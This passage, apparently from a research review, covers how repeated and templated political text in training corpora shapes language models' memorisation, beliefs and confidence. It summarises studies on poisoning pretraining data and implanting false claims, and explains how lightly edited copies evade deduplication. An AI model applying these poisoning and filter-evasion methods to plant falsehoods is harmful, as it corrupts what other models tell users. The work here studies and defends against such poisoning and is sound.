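The 2021 paper compared three versions of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on C4 as published, C4 without near-duplicate documents, and C4 without repeated passages. Each model generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one pass through the training data, 1.93% of the tokens generated by the model trained on the original corpus were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied from C4, compared with 0.19% for the model trained without near-duplicate documents and 0.14% for the model trained without repeated passages. Neither deduplication method made the models worse at predicting new text.

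When prompted with the first 32 tokens of a duplicated passage, the original model reproduced the continuation more than 40% of the time. The models trained on deduplicated text did so less often, but they still copied these passages more than ones that had occurred only once.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured how memorisation grows with the number of copies. They gave GPT-Neo models the beginnings of passages from The Pile, their training data, and counted a passage as memorised only if the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. Each doubling of the number of copies added about the same number of percentage points to the memorised share. The model with 2.7 billion parameters reproduced 53.6% of the passages that occurred 100 times, given 150 tokens of context. On this pattern, expanding from 100 outlets to 200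 would raise the memorised share of a news agency's text about as much as expanding from 10 to 20.

Carlini and colleagues also tested the three models from 2021. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, the model trained after exact substring removal had memorised 1.2%, compared with 3.6% for the model trained without deduplication. The benefit disappeared above about 100 copies, and memorisation was highest for passages with at least 408 copies. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the software misses some versions of heavily copied text. This is plausible because a passage on hundreds of sites has many chances to pick up small changes. The results also suggest that deduplication may help least with the most widely distributed political scripts.

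However, passages that occur often in a natural corpus also differ from others in content. Carlini and colleagues found that T5, another family of models, memorised passages with 138 to 158 copies more easily than passages with 159 to 196. Many of the passages with fewer copies were mostly blank space.

### Passages inserted at random

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by randomly choosing how often each passage would appear. They inserted extracts from books, Wikipedia passages about recent events, artificial biographies and other texts 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times into an already deduplicated corpus. They trained models with one and eight billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

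For the same number of copies, the models trained on the larger corpus generally memorised less. Memorisation therefore depends on how frequent a passage is relative to the rest of the corpus. In the smaller corpus, 256 copies amount to one for every 390 million tokens. If memorisation depended on this rate alone, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would need 38,400 copies for the same effect, although an experiment with two corpus sizes cannot establish such an exact rule. A larger corpus also offers little protection if a campaign's text grows as fast as the rest of the corpus. Increasing model size has the opposite effect to increasing corpus size, since the model with eight billion parameters memorised passages after fewer copies than the one with one billion.

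The timing of the copies also mattered. The finished model had not memorised them when all the insertions came in the first quarter of training, but it memorised more when they all came in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. A slogan from an old campaign might therefore fade during training, while one that officials repeat for decades would keep reappearing, at least if the documents come in a random order.

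Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found weak evidence of the opposite in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, the technical report on the Apertus models. Among the passages that Apertus reproduced best, those inserted during the first 9 trillion tokens of training appeared more strongly memorised than those inserted during the next 3 trillion. But the two groups may also have differed in complexity, so the *Hubble* result is the stronger evidence.

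*Hubble* also shows that testing whether a model recites a text can miss the effects of repetition. In the eight-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, four copies of a Wikipedia passage made its text measurably more probable, but word-for-word reproduction increased only at 16 copies. Even if a model doesn't recite a passage, its training corpus may therefore still contain enough copies to influence it.

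Repeated text also matters when developers fine-tune a trained model on a smaller collection. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, trained models on a million sequences from each of six collections. One model with 1.4 billion parameters memorised 0.015% of the sequences from general web pages, but 4.1% of those from chatbot conversations and 4.6% of those from company emails. Borkar and colleagues attribute most of the memorisation of chats and emails to duplicated and templated text. In a series of models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, memorisation grew as a power of model size, with an exponent between 0.39 and 0.83 depending on the collection, so a tenfold increase in size would multiply memorisation by 2.5 to 6.8.

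### Altered copies

Copies that escape deduplication because of small changes can still do harm, because models do not treat them as unrelated texts. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models*, published in its final form in January 2026, shows this. The researchers continued pretraining four small models on text containing artificial 100-token passages and altered versions of them. They then tested how easily they could tell from a model's token probabilities whether it had trained on a passage. They scored each altered copy by comparing its results with those for exact copies, on a scale where an exact copy counts as 1.

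Copies with ten of their 100 tokens replaced counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, depending on the model. With half the tokens replaced, they still counted for 0.13 to 0.19. Inserting extra tokens weakened copies even less. A copy with one random token inserted after every 20 counted for 0.83 in the one model tested this way.

Replacing one word in ten is also enough to hide a copy from a document comparison, as in the table above. Deduplication can therefore miss lightly edited text, which can still have more than half the effect of an exact copy on memorisation.

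An earlier study by the same group shows that a few edits are enough to escape exact substring removal. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, replaced four evenly spaced tokens in each 100-token passage. The longest stretch shared by any two copies then averaged 41 tokens, below the usual limit of 50. The score for recognising trained passages fell only from 0.90 to 0.86, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and a passage that occurred only once scored 0.59. Shilov and colleagues wanted to help writers detect unauthorised use of their work, but they warn that someone could plant misinformation in the same way.

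Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters, was trained with Goldfish loss, which leaves certain tokens out of the loss so that the model cannot learn a passage in full. This prevented it from memorizing nearly all the passages its developers inserted, even after 128 exposures. However, whether a token is left out depends on the 50 tokens before it, so an extra line break can change which tokens are left out. The model may then learn from one version of a text the tokens that were left out in another. The 22 passages recited most closely, out of 10,672 tested, all came from works that exist on the web in many versions, such as the Bible and the US Constitution. A leader's speech that hundreds of sites have formatted differently could be memorized in the same way.

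### Text with the same meaning in other words

A reworded copy of a text contributes far less to memorisation than a copy with small edits. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models*, paraphrases written by three language models contributed only 0.13 to 0.34 times as much as an exact copy, and those that kept more of the original word sequences contributed more. The researchers conclude that memorisation depends mostly on shared words and only slightly on shared meaning.

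In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) suggest that a text's meaning matters more in training as models improve. They translated each of 1,000 web documents into Chinese, French and German, then compared the versions' gradients, which represent how training on each version would change a model's parameters. In weaker models, the gradients of a document and its translation were often no more similar than those of two unrelated English documents, but in stronger models they were consistently more similar.

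The two findings are compatible. Reciting a passage requires its exact words, and *Mosaic Memory* tested only models of about one to three billion parameters. It acknowledges that larger models trained from scratch might behave differently. If Kazdan and colleagues are right, the larger the model, the more ten translations of a ministry's statement would affect it like ten copies, but a search for shared words would not connect the translations.

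Rewording may even help models learn facts. Wei and colleagues trained some of their models on varied paraphrases of the biographies instead of exact copies. At high numbers of copies, the larger model was better at supplying a person's details from the name alone when it had trained on paraphrases. The models trained this way still failed to answer paraphrased test questions. Even so, the result suggests that a state agency might teach a model its figures more effectively if its outlets reword its dispatches than if they all print the same text.

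Software can also search for documents with similar meanings by turning each document into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. Kazdan and colleagues did this for 192 million educational web pages from a corpus that had already been deduplicated. As they enlarged the sample beyond about ten million documents, close matches became much more common than expected from the trend in smaller samples. Deleting such matches would be risky with political text, because a program that compares only meaning could delete independent confirmation as well as copies. Two observer missions that independently report the same turnout produce documents with much the same meaning, and so do an agency report and its paraphrase.

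### What remains in real corpora

News remains unusually repetitive even after some deduplication. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* found that 13.63% of the documents in RealNews, a collection of 31 million news articles, were near-duplicates, compared with 3.04% of C4 and 0.39% of English Wikipedia. RealNews had already been filtered to remove articles whose first 100 characters matched, but that check misses copies with different datelines. In another news collection, for example, two otherwise identical items began with "MINEOLA, N.Y." and "(AP)".

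Newer corpora are deduplicated more strictly but still contain many repeated passages. SlimPajama's developers compared documents by their 13-word sequences and removed those with a similarity above 0.8, which cut the text by almost half and left 627 billion tokens. Under that rule, changing four scattered words is enough to keep a 400-word copy in the corpus. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* found more than 700,000 passages that each still occurred at least 1,000 times in SlimPajama.

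The researchers examined 100 passages with about 1,000 exact copies each. From a search of 5% of the corpus, they estimated that each passage had another 3,000 versions with at most a tenth of the tokens edited. At 0.6 to 0.8 of the effect of an exact copy each, these versions would have the same effect as 1,800 to 2,400 more copies, if the effects add up. Exact substring removal would delete many of the closest versions, but an average passage would still have about 2,500 versions with up to a fifth of the tokens edited. These counts cover text of every kind, including Wikipedia articles on French communes that follow a single template, so they do not measure how much of the repetition is news or politics.

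The Chinese part of CulturaX gives more direct evidence on political text, because the corpus had already been deduplicated when Waight, Yang and colleagues matched 3.1 million of its documents with state-coordinated articles. *CulturaX* (2023) describes using MinHash to compare whole documents within each language, then removing documents that shared a web address with another. This could catch a scripted article that two newspapers had posted with little else on the page, but could not be expected to catch the same article on a long page full of other stories. In the earlier example, an article with 400 sequences appears on a page with 10,000. Waight and colleagues would count that as a match, but J is only 0.04.

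The two measures can be compared directly. For documents of equal length, a cosine similarity of c, the measure that Waight and colleagues used, corresponds to

J = c / (2 − c).

Their cosine similarity threshold of 0.2 is therefore equivalent to a J of 0.11. A deduplication threshold of J = 0.8, as in SlimPajama, is equivalent to a cosine similarity of 0.89. Text between these two thresholds is similar enough to count as state-coordinated but too different for such a filter to remove.

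Perfect deduplication would still leave one copy of every article, and that copy would match. Waight and colleagues searched with about 730,000 articles, so these single copies would account for less than a quarter of the matches. Most of the other matches must be additional documents that share text with the same articles.

The procedure also had gaps that matter outside China. Because it handled each language separately, it could not detect translations. The CulturaX team also skipped deduplication for languages with fewer than 100,000 documents, nearly half of the languages in the dataset, to avoid shrinking their data further. Some of these languages may be largely confined to one country, and Waight and colleagues expect a government's text to have the most influence in such languages.

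### Which side loses its copies

Deduplication removes copies of accurate reporting as well as propaganda, so its effect on the balance between them depends on which copies are easier to detect. Suppose 80 sites carry an accurate agency report unchanged, and another 80 carry a false official account in 40 distinct versions. If deduplication leaves one copy of the report and all 40 versions of the false account, the probability that a frequency-matching model would give the false account rises from 0.5 to 40/41, or about 0.98.

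The opposite happens if newspapers must print the official text word for word while independent reporters each write their own. Deduplication therefore removes compulsory scripts more easily than official phrases that writers work into their own articles. Those phrases probably make up most of the CulturaX matches.

### Reasons to keep repeated pages

Some developers keep some repetition because people tend to copy text they consider important. A useful model should know the wording of a constitution or a famous speech. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* acknowledges that answering questions from memory requires memorisation. It also warns that exact substring removal can delete a text's attribution but leave its content. If hundreds of pages carry the same long notice that an article comes from a government press office, the program may strip the notice from most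 of them, and the model would then learn the claims but not who made them.

*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) treats a document's appearance in several collections as a sign of quality. It combines existing collections into new ones for languages such as Arabic, Turkish and Hindi, and records how many of the original collections contained each document. Models trained on documents found in several collections did as well as or better than models trained on a single collection. Appearing in several collections is evidence that a document is generally useful for training, because several teams' filters let it through. It is much weaker evidence that the document is true, since fluent, well-formatted government text might pass the same filters.

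FineWeb, a widely used English corpus built from many successive crawls of the web, removes near-duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so a page that stays online for years can appear many times. Its developers tried removing duplicates across all the crawls, but this brought little benefit, and in the oldest crawl the pages that remained were worse training material than the ones removed. FineWeb2, the multilingual successor, keeps one document from each group of near-duplicates and records the group's size. Developers can then repeat some documents during training, using weights that depend on the number of copies and on how often quality filters reject documents with that many copies. FineWeb2's developers report that this improves benchmark scores.

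These results are a good reason not to delete every repeated page, but general benchmarks do not test whether a model has a balanced view of a disputed election. Copying is a useful signal when many people independently decide that a text is worth republishing, but not when a government orders newspapers to print it or one company runs all the sites. Anyone building a corpus that gives more weight to copied pages would need to tell these cases apart, which the number of copies alone does not make possible.

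### The missing comparison

None of these experiments trained models on the same corpus with and without its templated political text. The 2021 paper compared models trained on different versions of C4, but only on how much they recited their training data and how well they predicted ordinary text. Waight and colleagues measured models' political answers, but not how repeated copies of a text affected them.

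A suitable experiment would start by marking official phrases and stock formats in a public corpus, perhaps with the five-word search that Waight and colleagues used. One model would train on the full corpus. Another would train on a version that keeps one example of each political template and replaces the rest with unrelated text of the same length. A third would train on a version with an equal amount of non-political boilerplate removed, such as legal notices, to show whether any difference came from removing repeated political text or from deduplication in general. The researchers would have to remove whole groups of similar documents, because Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* that leaving out one of many near-copies barely changes a model's predictions.

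All three models would then answer the same checkable questions about political events, each asked in several wordings. The researchers could compare the models' calibration and their log-likelihood differences between the official and the independently reported answers. A cheaper experiment could follow *Hubble*'s design and insert invented official statements at random, some as exact copies and others as templated variants, to test which kind of repetition changes the answers more.

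## Does repetition change what a model treats as true?

Researchers testing whether repetition has changed what a model treats as true, and not only what it can recite, have to ask about the claim in new words. Preferably, they also set tasks that depend on the claim without mentioning it. Several experiments do this and show that repetition can replace a correct answer with a false one. Their results differ on how far the change spreads and how long it lasts, partly because they repeat different things, from single sentences to thousands of varied documents. Most measure which of two answers a model prefers, and none measures calibration.

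### How often a fact must appear

*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) describes an early study from 2023, in which Kandpal and colleagues counted names in training text and found that models were better at connecting two names that often occurred together. But well-known facts also appear in more varied sentences and more kinds of document than obscure ones, so the number of appearances may not be what helps.

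Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How to inject knowledge efficiently?*, controlled how often each fact appeared in the training text. They took 28,108 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and filtered a corpus of educational web pages to remove every passage that contained all the words of any one of these facts. They then inserted each fact as a one-line statement, between 10 and 10,000 times, into 58 billion tokens of the filtered text and used the result to train seven models of 137 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch. They tested the models by turning each fact into a question with four possible answers and checking which answer each model gave the highest probability.

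Accuracy rose with the number of insertions, reached a peak and then fell, eventually below that of a model trained without the statements. Lv and colleagues describe the curve as

P(F) = a × F^b × e^(−cF),

where P is accuracy, F is the number of insertions, and a, b and c are constants fitted to each model. F^b represents the gain from repetition and e^(−cF) the loss from too much of it. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at F = b/c. Larger models peaked at fewer insertions, while training on 75 or 100 billion tokens moved the peak to more.

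Lv and colleagues raised the count for all the facts together, so their results don't show that a propaganda campaign would defeat itself by repeating one claim too often. At 10,000 insertions, the corpus contained about 281 million one-line statements. At ten tokens each, these would make up almost 5% of the text, and that much formulaic writing could harm a model in general. The corpus also contained no competing statements, so the experiment shows how models learn an unopposed fact but doesn't test which of two conflicting accounts they would come to favor.

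### Learning the text without learning the fact

Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared memorising a text with learning what it reports. They had GPT-4o invent about 100 events, write a structured fact sheet for each, and then write documents about it in five styles, such as news articles and blog posts. They then trained Llama and Gemma models on mixtures of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text, and tested them with multiple-choice questions about the events.

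Models trained on the fact sheets memorised them almost word for word, but their answers improved least. Models trained on the varied documents improved most, even when the researchers left out all the news articles or all the blog posts. When fiction made up half or all of the training text, models seemed to memorise the wording without ever learning anything more general.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the fact sheets, because there were far fewer of them and the models saw each one more often. The result could come from this extra repetition as much as from the uniform format. Scores also rose, though by slightly less, on questions about events that the researchers had kept out of training, so some of the improvement must have come from learning what the invented documents were generally like.

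### True and false versions in competition

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina and colleagues trained language models on true and false versions of the same facts. They chose 52 items from general knowledge, mathematics, chemistry and translation, and gave each a plausible false answer, such as "tiger" for the fastest animal or 1922 for the end of the First World War. Each item appeared in many forms, written like social media posts, encyclopedia entries, news, forum comments or academic prose. They then continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) on text in which 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the versions were false.

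When 10% of the versions were false, the models preferred the false answer in 5% to 9% of cases. The rate was 27% to 33% when half were false and above 55% when 90% or 100% were false, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. The share of answers that matched neither version mostly stayed between 25% and 35%, so false answers largely replaced correct ones. The abstract states that poisoning of "50–100%" flips over 55% of responses, but the rate at 50% in the detailed results is only about half that.

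Among answers that matched either the true or the false version, the share that were false roughly follows the share of false text in training. With 10% false text, 8% of the 3-billion-parameter model's final answers were false and 64% were correct, so 11% of the answers that matched a version were false. With 50% false text, that share was 36% to 51% across the models. This looks like frequency matching, with only modest protection from what the models had learned before. However, the totals would look much the same if the false versions were concentrated in some items and the models completely changed their answers to those items. Each item has only one false answer, so the result avoids the flaw Krestnikov identified in paired comparisons.

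Preferences tended to stay stable for long stretches and then switch quickly. When all the text was false, they shifted visibly after about 1,000 training steps. Churina and colleagues put this at about 100,000 tokens, but their appendix gives 1,024 tokens per step, which would make it about a million. The switches may look sudden partly because the measure counts an answer as false as soon as the log-likelihood difference drops below zero, so even a steady decline would look like a sudden switch.

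To locate the change inside the model, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts the vector at each layer into scores for possible next tokens. In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers, the correct answer's score minus the false answer's stayed close to zero in the middle layers and fell sharply near the end. At the last layer, this difference averaged −7.3 with 100% false text, −4.5 with 90% and −1.5 with 50%, but remained positive with 10%.

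A score near zero may only mean that the answer is not yet readable at that layer, so it doesn't establish that the model still encodes the correct answer and loses it in later layers. Churina and colleagues also replaced vectors in the poisoned models with vectors from clean ones, which restored up to 56.8% of the correct preferences. This helps show where the answer forms, but the correct answer may have come from the clean model's vector.

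The false answers carried over to other question formats and, less consistently, to Russian. In Russian, correct answers also declined, but unclear answers replaced a larger share of them than in English. Early in training, models produced fluent explanations for their false answers when asked, such as that helium has the atomic number 4 "because it has 4 protons in its nucleus". But the prompt already contained the false answer, and a model may produce a justification for whatever answer it is given. After more than 1,000 training steps, the false answers remained, but many explanations had turned into repetitive loops and scores on a common-sense test had fallen severely. By then the training had damaged the models more generally, so their answers are less reliable evidence of what repetition alone does.

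### False claims in a mostly unrelated corpus

The training text in *Layer of Truth* contained only the 52 items, so the shares in that paper are not shares of the web. At four examples per step over about 12,000 steps, a model was trained on roughly 900 examples of each item. On the web, a falsehood might account for half of what people write about an event and still be a tiny fraction of the corpus.

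Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to this in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on ordinary web text mixed with repeated claims favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The claims made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training text. The researchers then checked whether the models gave a higher probability to new statements favouring the promoted company than to the same statements with the names swapped.

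The largest model chose the promoted company in 52.5% of comparisons when its training text didn't include the claims. When the claims made up 0.001% of the text, or about half a million tokens, it chose the company in 63.7%. Ten times as many claims raised this to 71.2%, but another tenfold increase added almost nothing. Repeated claims can therefore shift a model's preference even when they are a tiny share of its training text.

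Most of the shift disappeared after the researchers trained the models to follow instructions. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, only 2.3 to 3.3 percentage points remained. When the claims had no question-and-answer labels, and so looked more like ordinary web text, an initial shift of 18.2 points vanished. Smaller models kept more of the shift.

In the experiment by Waight and colleagues, by contrast, a slant from scripted Chinese news survived instruction training. This may be because their model was trained on little besides that news in a separate stage shortly before instruction training. The topic may also explain the difference, since Graf and colleagues tested opinions about brands, and instruction training may teach a model to be even-handed about products without correcting a false death toll.

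### How firmly models hold a false claim

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, examined how deeply a model can adopt a claim. They trained models on machine-written documents that all treated one false claim as established, and on an equal number of ordinary web pages. Most of their tests used Llama 3.3 70B and covered 24 claims. Some were obviously false, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Others were plausible-sounding technical errors, or false versions of events from before or after the model's training data ended.

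The models used many of these claims in tasks that did not mention them. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F could use the wrong temperature when writing code for a smart oven. Warning a model that it had just learned something false reduced its belief only slightly. When another model pointed out contradictions over four turns of conversation, the trained models often defended the claims with details from the documents. More time to reason did not consistently reduce belief either. Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, switched between the false claim and the true one partway through its answer in at most about 10% of cases.

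Putting a claim in the prompt had a much shallower effect, and models often abandoned the claim when challenged. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found that when an ordinary model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source, whereas models trained on documents usually asserted the fact as their own knowledge. If political text has the same effect, a model may learn a ministry's figure and repeat it without mentioning the ministry. However, the documents in these experiments stated the claims outright, while news reports often attribute a figure to someone.

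Belief in the obviously false claims broke down most easily. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could recognise it as false when asked to find the error in a text. In tests of the models' internal states, classifiers trained on ordinary true and false statements labelled most of the implanted claims as true, but not the most blatant ones. Other classifiers, trained to tell implanted falsehoods from facts, picked out most of the falsehoods, but missed the claims about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

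Slocum and colleagues caution that a detectable difference does not necessarily mean that the model disbelieves a claim, since the machine-written documents had quirks, such as using more words for surprise. Their belief rates also exclude unclear answers, so a model that became hesitant about a claim instead of adopting it could look more convinced than it was.

### Consistency, credibility and varied wording

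Slocum and colleagues also revised their documents to see which features mattered. Making the documents agree with one another and state the claim more directly strengthened belief considerably, while making them more realistic had a much smaller effect. Citing famous institutions, invented ones or none made no difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but the revised documents also became more generic.

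This may still be compatible with the earlier evidence that models learn more from reliable sources and formal writing. Formal writing had its advantage when training documents disagreed, whereas here all the documents about the claim supported it. Credibility may matter little unless documents disagree. Political scripts tend to be direct and consistent, and Krestnikov's experiments with false rules also suggest that models learn falsehoods more readily when they are consistent.

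Whether varied wording strengthens a claim depends on how researchers test for it. Lv and colleagues found that stating a fact in ten different ways, ten times each, worked little better than stating it 100 times in one way, except in the smallest models. But their questions were close to the inserted statements, so a model could answer "What is the capital of X?" with little adaptation of "The capital of X is Y." Slocum and colleagues similarly found that varied documents made almost no difference to a model's answers to direct questions, but greatly improved its use of the claim in indirect ones.

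In another test, Slocum and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed but used fewer different documents, so the model saw each one more often. Belief in the more plausible claims hardly fell. Belief in one of the obviously false claims fell from 80% to 50% when the number of documents dropped from 40,000 to 2,000. Repeating the same texts may therefore be enough to make a model believe a plausible claim, while an implausible one needs more varied texts.

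Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, show that formulaic repetition can have a shallow effect. They trained eight models on 1,000 statements per country that gave the wrong capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital to the true one in 95.8% to 100% of cases. They then used the models' answers to true-or-false questions, such as whether the capital was among four named cities, to pick one city from eight. This method picked the false capital in only 2.7% to 21.3% of rounds, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after training on true statements.

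A model's answer to a direct question can suggest that its belief has completely changed even when the false answer has had little influence elsewhere. This may be because the false statements were so uniform or because Berlin is such an implausible capital of France.

A correct answer to a direct question can be just as misleading. One group of models learned false statements in place of true ones and was then trained further on the true statements. These models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons, but picked the right city in only 10.8% of rounds, below the 12.5% expected by chance. Models that had never learned the falsehoods picked the right city in 88.4% of rounds after the same further training. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, as they would on the web, the figure was 82.7%.

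These experiments concentrate on a few claims, so they can be a poor guide to ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that such training left clear signs of its topic inside a model even when it processed unrelated text. Mixing ordinary web text into the training data mostly removed these signs. Slocum and colleagues used such a mixture, but their models still brought up the implanted subjects somewhat more often than the original model.

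### Obscure claims and well-documented ones

Repetition may have less effect on facts that a model has already seen many times. Slocum and colleagues found some support for this. The more probability a model gave a false claim before training, the more strongly it held the claim afterwards. That initial probability explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most of their tests.

By contrast, Churina and colleagues found that answers shifted more on concrete, widely known facts than on specialised or dated ones. One possible reason is that the false answers to their simpler questions were common words, such as "tiger" or "ball", which a model can easily learn to produce. Their training text also contained none of the surrounding facts that normally support a well-known answer. It is therefore unclear from the two studies how much protection a well-documented fact has on the web.

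Models are probably most vulnerable to repeated false claims about recent or local events. A model may have seen nothing that contradicts a false report from a small town. *Believe It or Not* includes a similar case, with events after the model's training cutoff. Such events can also leave data voids, where searches return little reliable information, so the same false report may reach the model through both training and search.

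The illusory truth effect in humans offers little guidance on whether repetition changes what a model treats as true. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) repeated statements within a prompt, without any training, and each of the four models reacted differently. Only one showed the human pattern, in which repetition specifically increases perceived truth.

### From neutral facts to contested events

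A few of the implanted claims in *Believe It or Not* were political. One was that Kansans voted 52% to 48% in 2022 to approve an amendment restricting abortion. They rejected it, as *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) notes. Abortion is a contested subject, but the result of the vote is a matter of record. The example shows that researchers can study political falsehoods by implanting them, but it is little help in understanding events on which official accounts conflict.

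Tian and Rizoiu came closer with false posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Facebook users claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over fires they suspected were deliberately lit. The researchers trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the false posts, corrected versions or neutral text, then asked each copy for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

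Models trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three after the corrected posts and one after the neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the false figure of 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13, so a search for 183 alone would have missed most of the false answers.

The researchers then varied the number and the wording separately and collected 12 answers for each combination. Training passages about "arrests for arson" led to the false claim in seven answers when the passages gave the correct number, 24, and in eight when they gave 183. Passages that gave 183 but described charges never led to the false claim, although five of the answers repeated the number. A model can learn an accusation from repeated text without learning the accompanying figure. This matters for political scripts that keep the same accusation while the details change.

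This small study tested one claim in one model, with three training runs for each kind of text. It did not vary the number of copies or mix the false account with a competing one. Results on neutral facts should carry over best to checkable details of a contested event, such as a date or a death toll, because the training objective is the same. They are a weaker guide to claims about blame and motive, where each side may have thousands of documents and developers may have trained the model to present both views.

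A direct test would use invented events, so that the answers could not already be in the training data. Half the events could involve a neutral figure, such as attendance at a trade fair, and half a disputed one, such as the number of people killed at a protest. For each event, researchers would add two competing accounts to an ordinary pretraining corpus, one from a single official source and one from several independent reporters. They would separately vary how many copies of the official account appeared and whether those copies were identical or reworded, with the same numbers of copies for neutral and disputed events.

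Researchers could then test whether the models recite the text, which of the two answers they prefer when the question is reworded, and whether they use the figure in tasks that don't mention it. They could run these tests before and after instruction training. If the models responded to repetition the same way for trade fairs and protests, the results on neutral facts would apply at least to disputed figures. To test blame as well, the researchers could give both accounts the same death toll and vary only who fired first.

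## Does repetition make a model overconfident?

If repetition can change which answer a model prefers, it may also change how sure the model appears. Each copy of a claim raises the claim's token probability, so anyone who treats that probability as confidence will find the model surer, even though the copies add no evidence. In the earlier example of 80 copies against 20 reports, the model would by that measure be 80% confident in a false death toll. Users would notice the effect only if the confidence stated in the model's answers also rose.

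Higher confidence is overconfidence only if accuracy doesn't rise with it. Repeating a true claim may raise both, but repeating a false one may first make a model less sure of the truth. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiment with wrong capitals, a model with half a billion parameters was trained on 500 false statements per country and still gave the true capital a higher probability than the false one in 15 of 33 cases. In those 15 cases, the true capital's lead, measured as a difference in log-probability per token, shrank from 18.4 to 0.15.

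Token probabilities also may not be a form of confidence at all. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that a model that is 70% confident in an answer should give that answer every time to be right as often as possible. The probability that a model writes an answer and the probability that the answer is correct are therefore different quantities.

### Popular answers that are wrong

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, looked for signs of the effect in ordinary factual questions. They asked GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and four Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. The researchers had no access to the training data, so they used Wikipedia to estimate how often each fact appeared in it. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia pages in different languages linked to it, and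 its association with the subject of the question by the number of articles that mention both. They measured confidence as the average token probability of the answer.

The models were often far more confident than accurate. On songs, the largest Qwen model was right 18.5% of the time with an average confidence of 84.4%. GPT-3.5 did much better on films, with 94.2% accuracy and 98.6% confidence. Across models and topics, confidence in wrong answers averaged 76.5%.

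Ni and colleagues conclude that wrong answers tend to name entities that are more popular than the right one or occur more often with the subject. The strongest evidence comes from the basketball questions. Between 69% and 79% of the open models' wrong answers named a place more popular than the player's real birthplace. GPT-3.5's wrong answers had a median of 186 linked pages, compared with 75 for the correct ones.

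The drift is much harder to see for films and songs. In the open models, 44% to 64% of the wrong answers were more popular than the right one, compared with the half or so expected if right and wrong answers were equally popular. The wrong film directors GPT-3.5 named were less popular than the right ones, with a median of 5 linked pages against 21. The wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the right one did in only 4.5% to 10.1% of the open models' errors on films and 9% to 16% of their errors on songs.

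The stronger evidence is that when models gave wrong answers about films and songs, they were more confident if more articles mentioned both the subject and the answer. After controlling for the popularity of the subject and the answer, the rank correlation between confidence and the number of such articles was 0.18 to 0.50 for films and 0.14 to 0.66 for songs. It was highest for GPT-3.5 and was no weaker in larger Qwen2.5 models than in smaller ones. For basketball it was close to zero, perhaps because so few articles mention both a player and a birthplace.

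The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict whether an answer was right from the model's confidence and the popularity counts. Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.356 to 0.050. Most of the improvement in ECE had little to do with popularity. The same network reached an ECE of 0.052 from the model's confidence alone, because it learned to lower inflated scores in general. The popularity counts mainly helped the network tell right answers from wrong ones, raising the share it classified correctly from 77.1% to 83.7%.

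The article counts helped because an answer that often appears alongside its subject is usually right. The directors Llama 3 named correctly appeared with the film in a median of 11 articles, compared with none for those it named incorrectly. With copied propaganda, the same correction could make a model more confident in a false claim. If the false death toll appeared with the event on 80 web pages and the true one on 20, a correction based on page counts would raise confidence in the false figure.

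Popularity is also a poor measure of copying, because many independent writers mention a famous director in their own words. Ni and colleagues stress that their results are correlations, which do not show that frequent exposure caused the high confidence.

### Repeating some examples and not others

Miao and Kearns (2025) provide some causal evidence on whether repetition makes a model overconfident in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They fine-tuned four small models on 10,000 invented biographies and repeated a randomly chosen part of them. In one run, 5% of the examples appeared ten times each during the last third of training. The model's probabilities then moved away from the real frequencies of the facts and did not return. Miao and Kearns attribute this to overconfidence in the repeated examples.

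Yet the repetition also reduced that model's rate of false statements in free writing by about 40%, apparently because the model kept to facts it had learned well. Its accuracy on direct questions hardly changed. In the two GPT-2 models, however, early repetition reduced the rate of false statements and late repetition increased it.

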